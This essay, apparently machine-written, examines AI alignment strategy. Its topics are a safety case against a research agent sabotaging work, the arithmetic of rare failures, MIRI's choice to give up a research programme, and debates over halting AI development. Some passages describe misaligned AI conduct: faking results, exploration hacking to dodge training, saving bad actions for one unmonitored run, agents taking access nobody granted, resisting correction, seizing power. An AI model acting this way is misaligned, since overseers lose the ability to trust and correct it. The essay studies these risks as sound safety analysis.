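Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

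1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The agent might undermine its training by never trying certain strategies, so that the training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out reliably.

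The claim that good play leads to correct answers needs a proof, and ordinary debate has a loophole. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a huge number is prime. It splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can learn from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but to win the debate it has to find a range that does contain a factor, which may be infeasible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

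Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the game so that the opponent only estimates how likely each step is to be true. The first model then gains points only by correctly predicting whether an estimate is too high or too low, so it gains little from a flaw that neither side can locate. They prove that at equilibrium the first model answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε depends on how well the debate meets two conditions. The model must be able to answer every sub-question, and small errors in the steps must not greatly change the conclusion.

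These conditions become very strict for long arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of judging whether most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. In this case, errors in the steps can grow at most fourfold in the conclusion. If a debate has ten levels of this kind, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 420 million. With two levels, the limit is about one in 6,400. The theorem addresses an important loophole, but its guarantee is therefore practical only for short or very stable arguments.

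The claim about the remaining errors depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, one in a thousand is bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. An average run contains 10. If the bad actions are independent, about one run in four million reaches 30. If the agent could continue its sabotage from one run to the next, it would reach 30 within three runs about half the time, which is why the company resets the data centre. But the agent might behave perfectly in 99 runs and save all its bad actions for the hundredth. Its average error rate would be the same, so the company needs a limit on bad actions in each run as well as on the average rate.

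Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch is still progress on the remainder test because it replaces the vague question of whether an agent is safe with several questions that researchers can study separately, such as how to detect exploration hacking and how often human judges make systematic mistakes.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of development, not just because the aircraft passed test flights. A safety case that developers write at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision without scrutinizing it. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, whose main evidence is about training. But the sketch starts from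 a pre-trained model, so it doesn't cover the hazards of the system's whole life.

### One failure in a million

Most partial answers leave some failures. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If each failure is a wrong restaurant booking, this is an excellent record. Now suppose that each use has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a billion uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

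1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, the chance of failure per use would have to be about one in 100 billion. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion runs without a failure, or 300 for every actual use. Developers would need other evidence, such as a proof or a physical limit on what the system can do.

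The 63% figure assumes that each use fails independently of the others. If the danger came from a single hidden flaw that a model either has or lacks, a billion uses might be hardly more likely to cause a catastrophe than a single use. But if the model did have the flaw, all its copies could fail at once.

Großmann gives competition, along with heavy use and the spread of failures through copying, as a reason that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. Competition may favour systems that put performance or their own persistence ahead of alignment, so a failure rate that is low today may rise.

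People might catch errors and repair them, as banks do with mistaken payments. Whether this works depends partly on how quickly they do it. Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures before someone repairs it. The original 1,000 failures then lead to 2,000 in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If it is one or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

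Repair also fails in three other situations. A single failure may do irreversible harm, as in the example of catastrophe. People may not recognise the failure, as when a research agent fakes a result convincingly. Or the system may resist repair because it isn't corrigible. Großmann's argument is strong in these situations, but it doesn't show that rare failures are unacceptable where people can recognise, contain and undo them.

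Developers can sometimes make a system low-stakes without making it fail less often. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the offline data centre and the resets limit how much harm a given number of errors can do. Buhl and colleagues think early advanced systems might do essential alignment research under these conditions, which is the kind of help Carlsmith hopes for. But they doubt the most dangerous superhuman systems could ever be low-stakes, and a small average error rate would not be enough for those systems.

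## When should a research effort that keeps failing be given up?

Researchers can give up a formulation, a research programme or a whole field, and each decision requires different evidence. A formulation is a particular statement of what a solution must look like. Soares and colleagues, for instance, looked for a single utility function that meets all five demands of the shutdown problem. A research programme is a continuing line of work by researchers who share some basic assumptions, such as the need to understand agents mathematically before making them safe. The field of alignment contains many such programmes.

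Researchers lose the least when they give up a particular formulation of a problem. Nobody has found the utility function that Soares and colleagues wanted, and Thornley's theorems help to explain why. Designers have alternatives, such as agents that are neutral about when they shut down, so they lose little by dropping the single-reward maximiser as a design for a corrigible agent. The maximiser remains useful as a model of what could go wrong.

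### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The best-known test for a struggling programme comes from *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* by the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1968). In his account, scientists protect a hard core of basic claims and adjust other assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

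Adding an assumption to save a theory can succeed or fail. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and the oddity went unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

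Alignment researchers mostly design systems instead of explaining nature, so a reasonable equivalent of a successful prediction is a good result that nobody adjusted the design to produce. By this standard, the work on compensating rewards looks degenerating, because each change removed one fault and exposed another. Thornley's work on neutrality looks more progressive. The two language models trained for neutrality became less willing to give something up to influence their shutdown, as the theory predicts, although their training had included no questions about this.

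Lakatos thought it could be rational, though risky, to stay with a degenerating programme, because some recover. Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), objected that this leaves the test without a time limit. If scientists may wait for a recovery, they can always wait a little longer, so the test never gives them a reason to stop. If they set a limit, they may give up just before the recovery, which is the kind of mistake Lakatos wanted to prevent.

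Feyerabend is right that the test doesn't tell anyone when to stop. This is less of a problem if we distinguish, as the philosopher Larry Laudan did in 1977, between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. A scientist may reasonably pursue a theory that has solved few problems if it has recently been solving them quickly. The distinction matters a great deal in safety work, where people should demand far more of a design before relying on it than before studying it. An operator shouldn't yet trust neutrality training to keep a powerful agent under control, but a researcher can have good reason to work on it.

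Researchers can decide whether to continue a programme by comparing it with the other work they could do next, without having to set a date on which it counts as failed.

### Two long failures in mathematics

In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to derive all of mathematics from fixed axioms and to prove, by simple reasoning about strings of symbols, that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. He also wanted a procedure for deciding whether any given statement follows from the axioms. Gödel's theorems of 1931 defeated the plan for a consistency proof, at least as most mathematicians understood it. If the axioms can't prove their own consistency, simpler reasoning presumably can't either. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such decision procedure exists.

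These results ended Hilbert's aims as he had stated them, but mathematicians made progress by weakening one demand at a time. Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent using one principle stronger than Hilbert's programme allowed. Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure for elementary geometry rather than for all of mathematics. The idealised machine that Turing invented for his proof became a foundation of computer science. The impossibility proofs showed mathematicians which demands to weaken, probably more clearly than a string of failed attempts would have.

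Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's last theorem, after failing for more than 350 years. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*<sup>*n*</sup> + *y*<sup>*n*</sup> = *z*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Before finding a general proof, mathematicians settled many special cases. In 1847, Gabriel Lamé announced a general proof, but it wrongly assumed that certain numbers can be factorised in only one way. Ernst Kummer's work on that difficulty helped to found a new branch of number theory.

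The solution came from a different approach. In 1986, Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's claim would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. Andrew Wiles spent seven years working to prove enough of that conjecture to establish Fermat's claim. He announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help.

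In 1980, someone who counted three centuries of failed attempts to prove Fermat's claim would have learned little about Wiles's method, because nobody had tried it. But persistence doesn't always lead to a solution. People tried for over 2,000 years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done. The length of time people have failed to solve a problem therefore isn't enough alone to tell whether it is hard or impossible. Mathematicians could also wait for a proof of Fermat's claim because the delay did no serious harm.

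### What repeated failure shows

Failed attempts are stronger evidence that a problem is unsolvable if they would probably have succeeded on a solvable one. Imagine 1,000 problems, half of them solvable, and suppose that each serious attempt on a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success. After five attempts on each, about 164 of the 500 solvable problems remain unsolved, along with all 500 unsolvable ones. The chance that an unsolved problem is solvable is then 164 in 664, or about 25%. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, about 387 solvable problems remain unsolved and the chance is about 44%.

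| Failed attempts | Chance it is solvable, if attempts succeed 20% of the time | Chance it is solvable, if attempts succeed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 20 | 1% | 26% |

The starting probability matters too. Someone who starts at 90% is still at about 75% after five failures, assuming the higher success rate. In general, if each attempt on a solvable problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* failures multiply the odds that the problem is solvable by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

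Nobody knows how often attempts to solve alignment problems succeed. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and that half of solvable problems are easy, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Five failures then lower the chance that the problem is solvable from 50% to about 35%. The chance that the next attempt will succeed falls proportionally more, from 6.3% to 3.4%, because a solvable problem that is still unsolved after five attempts is probably a hard one. Repeated failure is therefore stronger evidence that the next attempt will fail than that the problem has no solution.

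The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one reader argued that they haven't been. By the reader's estimate, perhaps 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them thought about it in similar terms. The reader compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Those physicists shared a wrong idea about space and time, so their failures were little evidence of whether physics could explain light.

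Suppose that five attempts share an assumption that, if the problem is solvable, has an even chance of being right. Each attempt then succeeds 40% of the time if the assumption is right and never if it is wrong, so its overall chance of success is 20%. Five failures lower the chance that the problem is solvable from 50% to 35%, whereas five independent attempts with the same 20% chance would lower it to 25%. Further failures of this kind can never lower it below one third, because they don't test approaches that drop the assumption.

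This is why failure counts most against a formulation, less against a programme and least against the field. If fifty proposed utility functions failed, that would be strong evidence that researchers won't find a good one, but weak evidence against designs that don't use a utility function.

### When a low probability is enough

A small chance of success can still justify a lot of research. Suppose a problem has a 25% chance of being solvable, and the next attempt would succeed 20% of the time if it is. The attempt then has a 5% chance of success. If a solution would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, the attempt lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points on average. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the attempt saves an expected 2,500 lives. Even after fifteen failures, when the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen to about 1%, the next attempt would save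 more than 100 lives on average. Few projects a small team could take on do as much good.

This argument fails if the same team could reduce the risk more in another way. Suppose it could lower the risk by half a percentage point by working on policy instead, which amounts to 5,000 lives. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, both figures would be a thousand times larger, and policy would still be twice as good. So high stakes are a reason to work on reducing the risk, but not to prefer one way of doing it.

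A deadline weakens the case for slow projects. If the research has only a one-in-five chance of finishing before people build the dangerous system, its expected benefit drops from 2,500 lives to 500. The estimates are also doubtful when the probabilities are very small. Supporters of almost any project could claim it had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a disaster, and nobody could check whether the true figure was a thousand times lower.

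### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI, which published the 2015 corrigibility paper, has publicly made this decision. In 2017, it began looking for a way to build AI that would be easier to align than ordinary machine learning. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares, one of its leaders, as writing that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. He also wrote that the field was working to a deadline, so researchers whose work was going slowly enough would do better to switch to something else. That partly answers Feyerabend, since outside events set the time limit, not a rule about good science.

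MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders can't easily judge which of Soares's explanations is right. A private failure also gives other researchers much less to work with. Lamé's failed proof of Fermat's claim was public, so other mathematicians could learn from exactly where it went wrong.

In January, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected, which made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seem more achievable. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. In June, MIRI (2024) parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which studied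 the mathematics of agents, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such work would produce significant results in time.

MIRI's January announcement reports that Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather people first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter humans who result. MIRI didn't conclude that alignment is impossible. On this view, the problem probably has a solution, but people without enhanced intelligence won't find it before they need it.

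Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to help regulators, for example on safety standards, and expected that over the next one to three years, influencing AI companies would achieve more than regulation.

MIRI has continued its new strategy. MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team, and said it still supported a small amount of alignment research. A lack of money doesn't seem to be keeping that research small. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million on top of $3.4 million from its fundraiser, which together roughly tripled its reserves.

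MIRI was right to compare research with an alternative instead of asking only whether research might succeed. Whether its conclusion was right depends on how slowly the research was going and how much policy work could achieve, and both estimates are hard to check. The decision is evidence mainly against MIRI's own approach to alignment. MIRI was pessimistic about most other approaches too, but it hadn't tried them and failed.

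### The case for continuing theoretical work

Several readers of the June newsletter objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the time. One wrote that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep funding it. The employee thought that, on balance, it was good that the work existed.

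The reader's formula can support either side. Suppose an organisation has 10 units of effort, each unit of policy work gains one year, and each unit of research adds one insight a year. If nobody else does research, the organisation should divide its effort equally, which yields 5 × 5 = 25 insights. Putting all its effort into policy would gain ten years but produce no insights. But if other groups already supply 10 units of research, an equal split yields 5 × 15 = 75 insights, and putting everything into policy yields 10 × 10 = 100. MIRI could therefore be right to leave technical research even though it would be a disaster if everyone did.

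Few other researchers do theoretical work. If the estimate of 10 to 20 original thinkers is even roughly right, losing one team matters a lot, and a newcomer with different assumptions could add more than another person in a crowded area. The reader who made this estimate also pointed out that conceptual work often shows no visible progress until shortly before it succeeds, citing Newton, Darwin and Einstein. These examples have the same selection bias as Fermat's theorem, since people remember the strange projects that worked. But they do show that a lack of visible progress is only weak evidence that this kind of research will fail.

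Another reader, who was helping the Agent Foundations team to find a new home, thought its research should be ready in case AI systems could soon speed it up. A speedup would strengthen the case for continuing even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed, because a 1% chance is worth taking far more often when an attempt takes a day instead of five years. The speedup would help less if people couldn't tell a good theory from a plausible bad one. Proofs are easier to check than most ideas, but someone still has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit real systems.

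Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is unsolvable, but he doesn't treat this as a reason to stop safety research. He thinks that solving easier versions of the problem could provide a proof of concept and a set of safety mechanisms, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that people should study the problem in detail before they accept that it has no solution. This advice is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no partial safety where extinction is at stake. The advice seems better than the claim, because research that halves the risk of extinction is worth a great deal even if no research could reduce it to zero.

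### Preparing for failures

Großmann worries that people will delay other measures while they wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. He wants them to invest now in reducing the harm AI does and in making institutions more resilient. For example, AI agents could overwhelm a public body with applications or comments, which used to take too much work to produce in such numbers. He thinks developers and the affected institutions should be ready to respond to such problems together. He also wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable, and continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society instead of a single certificate before release.

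Much of this would be worth doing even if alignment were solvable, because Großmann also argues that well-behaved systems can cause harm when they interact with each other or with their surroundings. In one of his examples, a program sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the program responds by sending still more. This can happen even if the program does exactly what it was told. The case for resilience is therefore stronger, because it doesn't depend on his claim that alignment is unsolvable.

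Großmann's argument is a weaker case for moving money out of alignment research. He says that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, and that much of the research gives useful insight into how models fail. Alignment and resilience work also need different people, since someone who proves theorems about shutdown may not be much help in redesigning a benefits office. Resilience would help a public body recover from a flood of false applications, but stronger institutions might not be enough to regain control of a system that resisted correction and was more capable than people. Großmann's argument is a good reason to start building resilience now, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between the two, because he doesn't estimate how much harm each would prevent per pound.

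## Should advanced AI be built while the problems are open?

The argument against building advanced AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If people build advanced AI without a solution to alignment, the result is likely to be a catastrophe.
2. Nobody has a solution, and nobody is close to one.
3. So people should not build advanced AI until they have a solution, or ever if there can't be one.

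The conclusion also assumes that people can refrain from building advanced AI, and that refraining does less harm than the catastrophe it avoids. "Advanced AI" in this debate usually means superintelligence, or systems that could soon lead to it, and hardly anyone wants to ban less capable systems such as delivery robots.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

MIRI accepts the whole argument. *The Problem* (2024) defends the first premise in four steps: AI progress won't stop at the human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. MIRI supports the first step with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of Go and within three days could beat any human. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present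 methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI calls for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

If each of the four steps in MIRI's argument has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 60% each, it is about 13%. Someone could therefore think each step is more likely than not and still expect to survive. But few people would accept a 13% risk of death in other settings, such as a flight.

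In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's step from alien motivations to disaster, arguing that an AI with such motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, a translation program might care about something no human would recognise and still translate every contract correctly, because its odd goal never gives it a reason not to. This is much less demanding than giving an AI good values. But the inputs that matter include the AI's first real opportunity to seize power, which trainers can't safely rehearse.

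In *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, Lutz distinguishes an AI that is unable to kill everyone from one that chooses not to. He thinks inability is becoming a weaker protection because companies are working hard to make their systems more capable. Many people who would go ahead with building advanced AI still rely on that protection. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects depend on the people and institutions that adopt it. On this view, a brilliant program can't do much until someone gives it a bank account, a factory or a password, and each of those decisions gives people time to learn from mistakes.

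Großmann agrees that institutions matter but points out that they adapt to AI too. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers, for instance, can't easily switch off the program that replaced them. The Hugging Face incident also fits poorly with the normal-technology view, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them. But it caused little damage, and people regained control.

Others doubt that AI will improve as explosively as the argument requires. Thorstad has argued that good ideas become harder to find and that the slowest part of a process limits the rest, so AI that helps to build better AI may not set off runaway growth. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for alarm in the growing share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. These are good reasons to doubt confident predictions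 of an explosion, but a slower rise in ability could still end in systems that people can't control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and the right choices can make it very small. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. MIRI's prediction is about present methods and Amodei's is about better ones, so the two don't quite contradict each other. MIRI and Amodei disagree about whether the better methods will arrive in time.

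### The argument that nobody should ever build it

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think no solution can exist. Their argument concerns machinery that maintains itself, such as an automated economy that has its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories and needs no human workers. The argument doesn't assume that any AI has bad goals.

1. Parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery must keep making new ones.
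2. The parts and programs vary over time, and each variation has side effects on its surroundings.
3. Variations whose side effects help them to last or spread become more common, whether or not any system intends this.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. A human body needs something close to room temperature throughout its life, whereas hardware tolerates a far wider range and its manufacture requires extremes.
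5. No control system can detect and correct all the side effects. It consists of the same kind of parts, measures only a tiny fraction of the world, and reacts after a delay.
6. The environment therefore drifts towards what the machinery needs, until people can't survive in it.

Landry and Ellen call this substrate-needs convergence. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years to cause extinctions across whole ecosystems.

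One critic replied that an AI which cared about people would foresee the drift and prevent it. Ellen answered that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. The parasite *Toxoplasma* makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, although rats are far more capable than the parasite. The critic also suggested that the AI could use error-correcting codes to keep its copies identical. Ellen replied that such codes can repair a flipped bit, but that it is unclear what counts as an error at higher levels, such as the behaviour of a whole network.

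Machines could evolve. Suppose one program in a million is a variant that makes 1% more copies of itself per cycle than the others. If nobody interferes, that variant makes up about three quarters of all programs after 1,500 cycles. But if inspectors remove 2% of its copies each cycle, it dies out. The inspectors only have to remove harmful variants faster than those variants spread. They don't have to track every side effect.

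Ellen accepts that the question is whether people can achieve enough control, not complete control. His best reply to the example is that selection favours whatever the inspectors miss. But a side effect that threatens human survival has to change something large, such as the air or the climate, and people can measure that change without tracing each cause. Refrigeration gases called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, so countries banned them, and the layer has largely recovered. Stuart Russell mentions this case in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026) as a model for international rules on AI.

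The ban worked because the chemical industry depended on people who could change it. The strongest part of Landry and Ellen's case is that a fully automated economy might not depend on people at all. That is a good reason never to build an economy that runs without people and that they can't correct, but a much weaker reason never to build any advanced AI, because the argument doesn't cover systems that need people to repair them. Ellen also makes a modest proposal that doesn't depend on his being right. He suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions looking for a solution could spend a few million finding out whether one is impossible.

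### Slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised people who had called for extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

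Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, just as experiments on bacteria would teach little about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This is also an argument for halting at the present level, since researchers could go on studying the models they already have. His case for slowing down rather than halting therefore depends on his other arguments, about rivals and lost benefits.

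Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). Regulators could block training, internal use or release. After producing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

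Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that the driver should stop the car, while Amodei proposes to slow down a little.

Häggström supposes that dangerous capabilities might be six model generations away. Under the voluntary measure, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is much closer. Even this is an upper limit on the time gained, because engineers could keep using older models to improve AI during each wait. Häggström's criticism is therefore right about the voluntary measure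 but weaker against the proposed law.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Singh reports that OpenAI's Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a minimum standard of safety. In Congress, a bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

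### Demanding evidence first

Russell told NDTV that AI needs a "barrier across the track", which a system may cross only once its developers have shown that it is safe, as with aeroplanes and medicines. He objects to treating the problem as one of speed, and added that Amodei was really asking for such a barrier too.

In October 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported an interview with Russell about OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. His claim is narrower than the headline suggests, and narrower than Landry and Ellen's. According to InternetUA (2026), he thinks we can't build machines that know exactly what people want and are perfectly aligned with them. He compares fixed goals to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

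Russell doesn't conclude from this that safe AI is impossible. ERR's *TI pioneer* (2026) reports that he still favours AI that is never certain of its objective, as in the off-switch game, together with a cryptographic shutdown mechanism that a dangerous model can't disable. His remarks are therefore evidence against one formulation of alignment, and he offers another. However, a robot with a faulty model of human values can still bypass its off switch.

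The comparison with aeroplanes is incomplete because a new aeroplane can crash on a test flight, but it can't escape from the airfield and copy itself. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did damage during an evaluation, so a certificate required only before release would have come too late. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That wouldn't prevent harm before release either. Amodei's rules on training and internal use address this risk better. Russell also told NDTV that countries need firm guarantees that nobody can build an AI that escapes human control, which no release certificate could provide.

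### What waiting would cost

Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented.

A rough calculation shows how large those costs would have to be to justify going ahead. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose a delay costs the lives that AI would have saved in that time, but lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by more than:

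| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Two-year delay | Fifty-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.15 percentage points | 3.75 percentage points |
| 30 million | 0.75 percentage points | 18.75 percentage points |

Singh reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If Hubinger is right, a two-year delay that removed a tenth of that risk would be worthwhile in either row. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should reject even the two-year delay. A fifty-year halt would have to reduce the risk much more to be worthwhile, so a halt "until solved" is much harder to justify if the solution is distant. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent their lives and a delay mostly wouldn't.

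The calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk, and Amodei's main objection to stopping is that it might not. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing to do more research would reduce this to 5%. Suppose also that the pause gives a careless rival a 25% chance of building powerful AI first, and that the rival would then have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk with a pause is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% = 11.25%, which is higher than the 10% risk without one.

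This is a strong objection to one company or country stopping alone. It doesn't apply to MIRI's proposal for an international halt, unless countries would cheat. Amodei calls a halt infeasible as well as undesirable, but its feasibility depends partly on whether people like him support it. Russell thinks countries share an interest in an agreement, since a system that escapes control threatens everyone, whoever built it.

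Slowing down could also concentrate power. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that companies gain an advantage over everyone else when they keep their best models for their own research. He would rather open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible. Russell takes the opposite view of openness. According to ERR, he compares the spread of capable open models to handing weapons to billions of people. Howard's worry is a good reason to put any limits under public control, but his remedy would increase the risk of losing control of AI, because one careless user among millions could be enough to cause it.

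### What would "until solved" require?

What MIRI's condition requires depends on what counts as a solution. Carlsmith's definition requires people to have built superintelligent agents, so a halt that lasted until then would never end, because it would forbid building them. A halt that lasted until there was a guarantee across all conditions of use would also be permanent if Großmann is right that such guarantees are unattainable. If a proof that some safe superintelligence could exist were enough, the halt would end even if nobody knew how to build one.

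A workable condition has to rest on evidence that people can collect before they build the system. Someone would have to decide which systems it covers, how much risk is acceptable, what evidence is enough and who judges it. Requiring a safety case before each large training run could provide the structure for this. If the law allowed at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, though, a panel that thought like Hubinger would refuse permission, while one that thought like Amodei might grant it on the same evidence. No test can measure such a probability directly, so the choice of judges could matter more than the legal limit.

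Amodei's thresholds have the same difficulty. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The law would amount to the halt that MIRI wants if the agency demanded more evidence of safety than anyone can now provide, and would change very little if the agency demanded only what companies already do. Much of the difference between "pacing" and "halting until solved" is therefore about who has to prove what, and the two positions are closer than the slogans suggest.

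Großmann thinks the idea of waiting for a solution rests on a misunderstanding of safety, partly because systems that behave well individually can still cause harm together. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. A safety certificate for one model may therefore be weak evidence of how a thousand copies would behave together. Developers would also need to renew the certificate as the model's uses changed.

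Aviation uses the kind of continuous oversight Großmann describes. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. They could correct that mistake because the rest of the world survived it. Continuous oversight suits harms that people can notice and reverse. But people would have to be confident enough in a system that might permanently take control before they switched it on, even if they never regarded alignment as solved.
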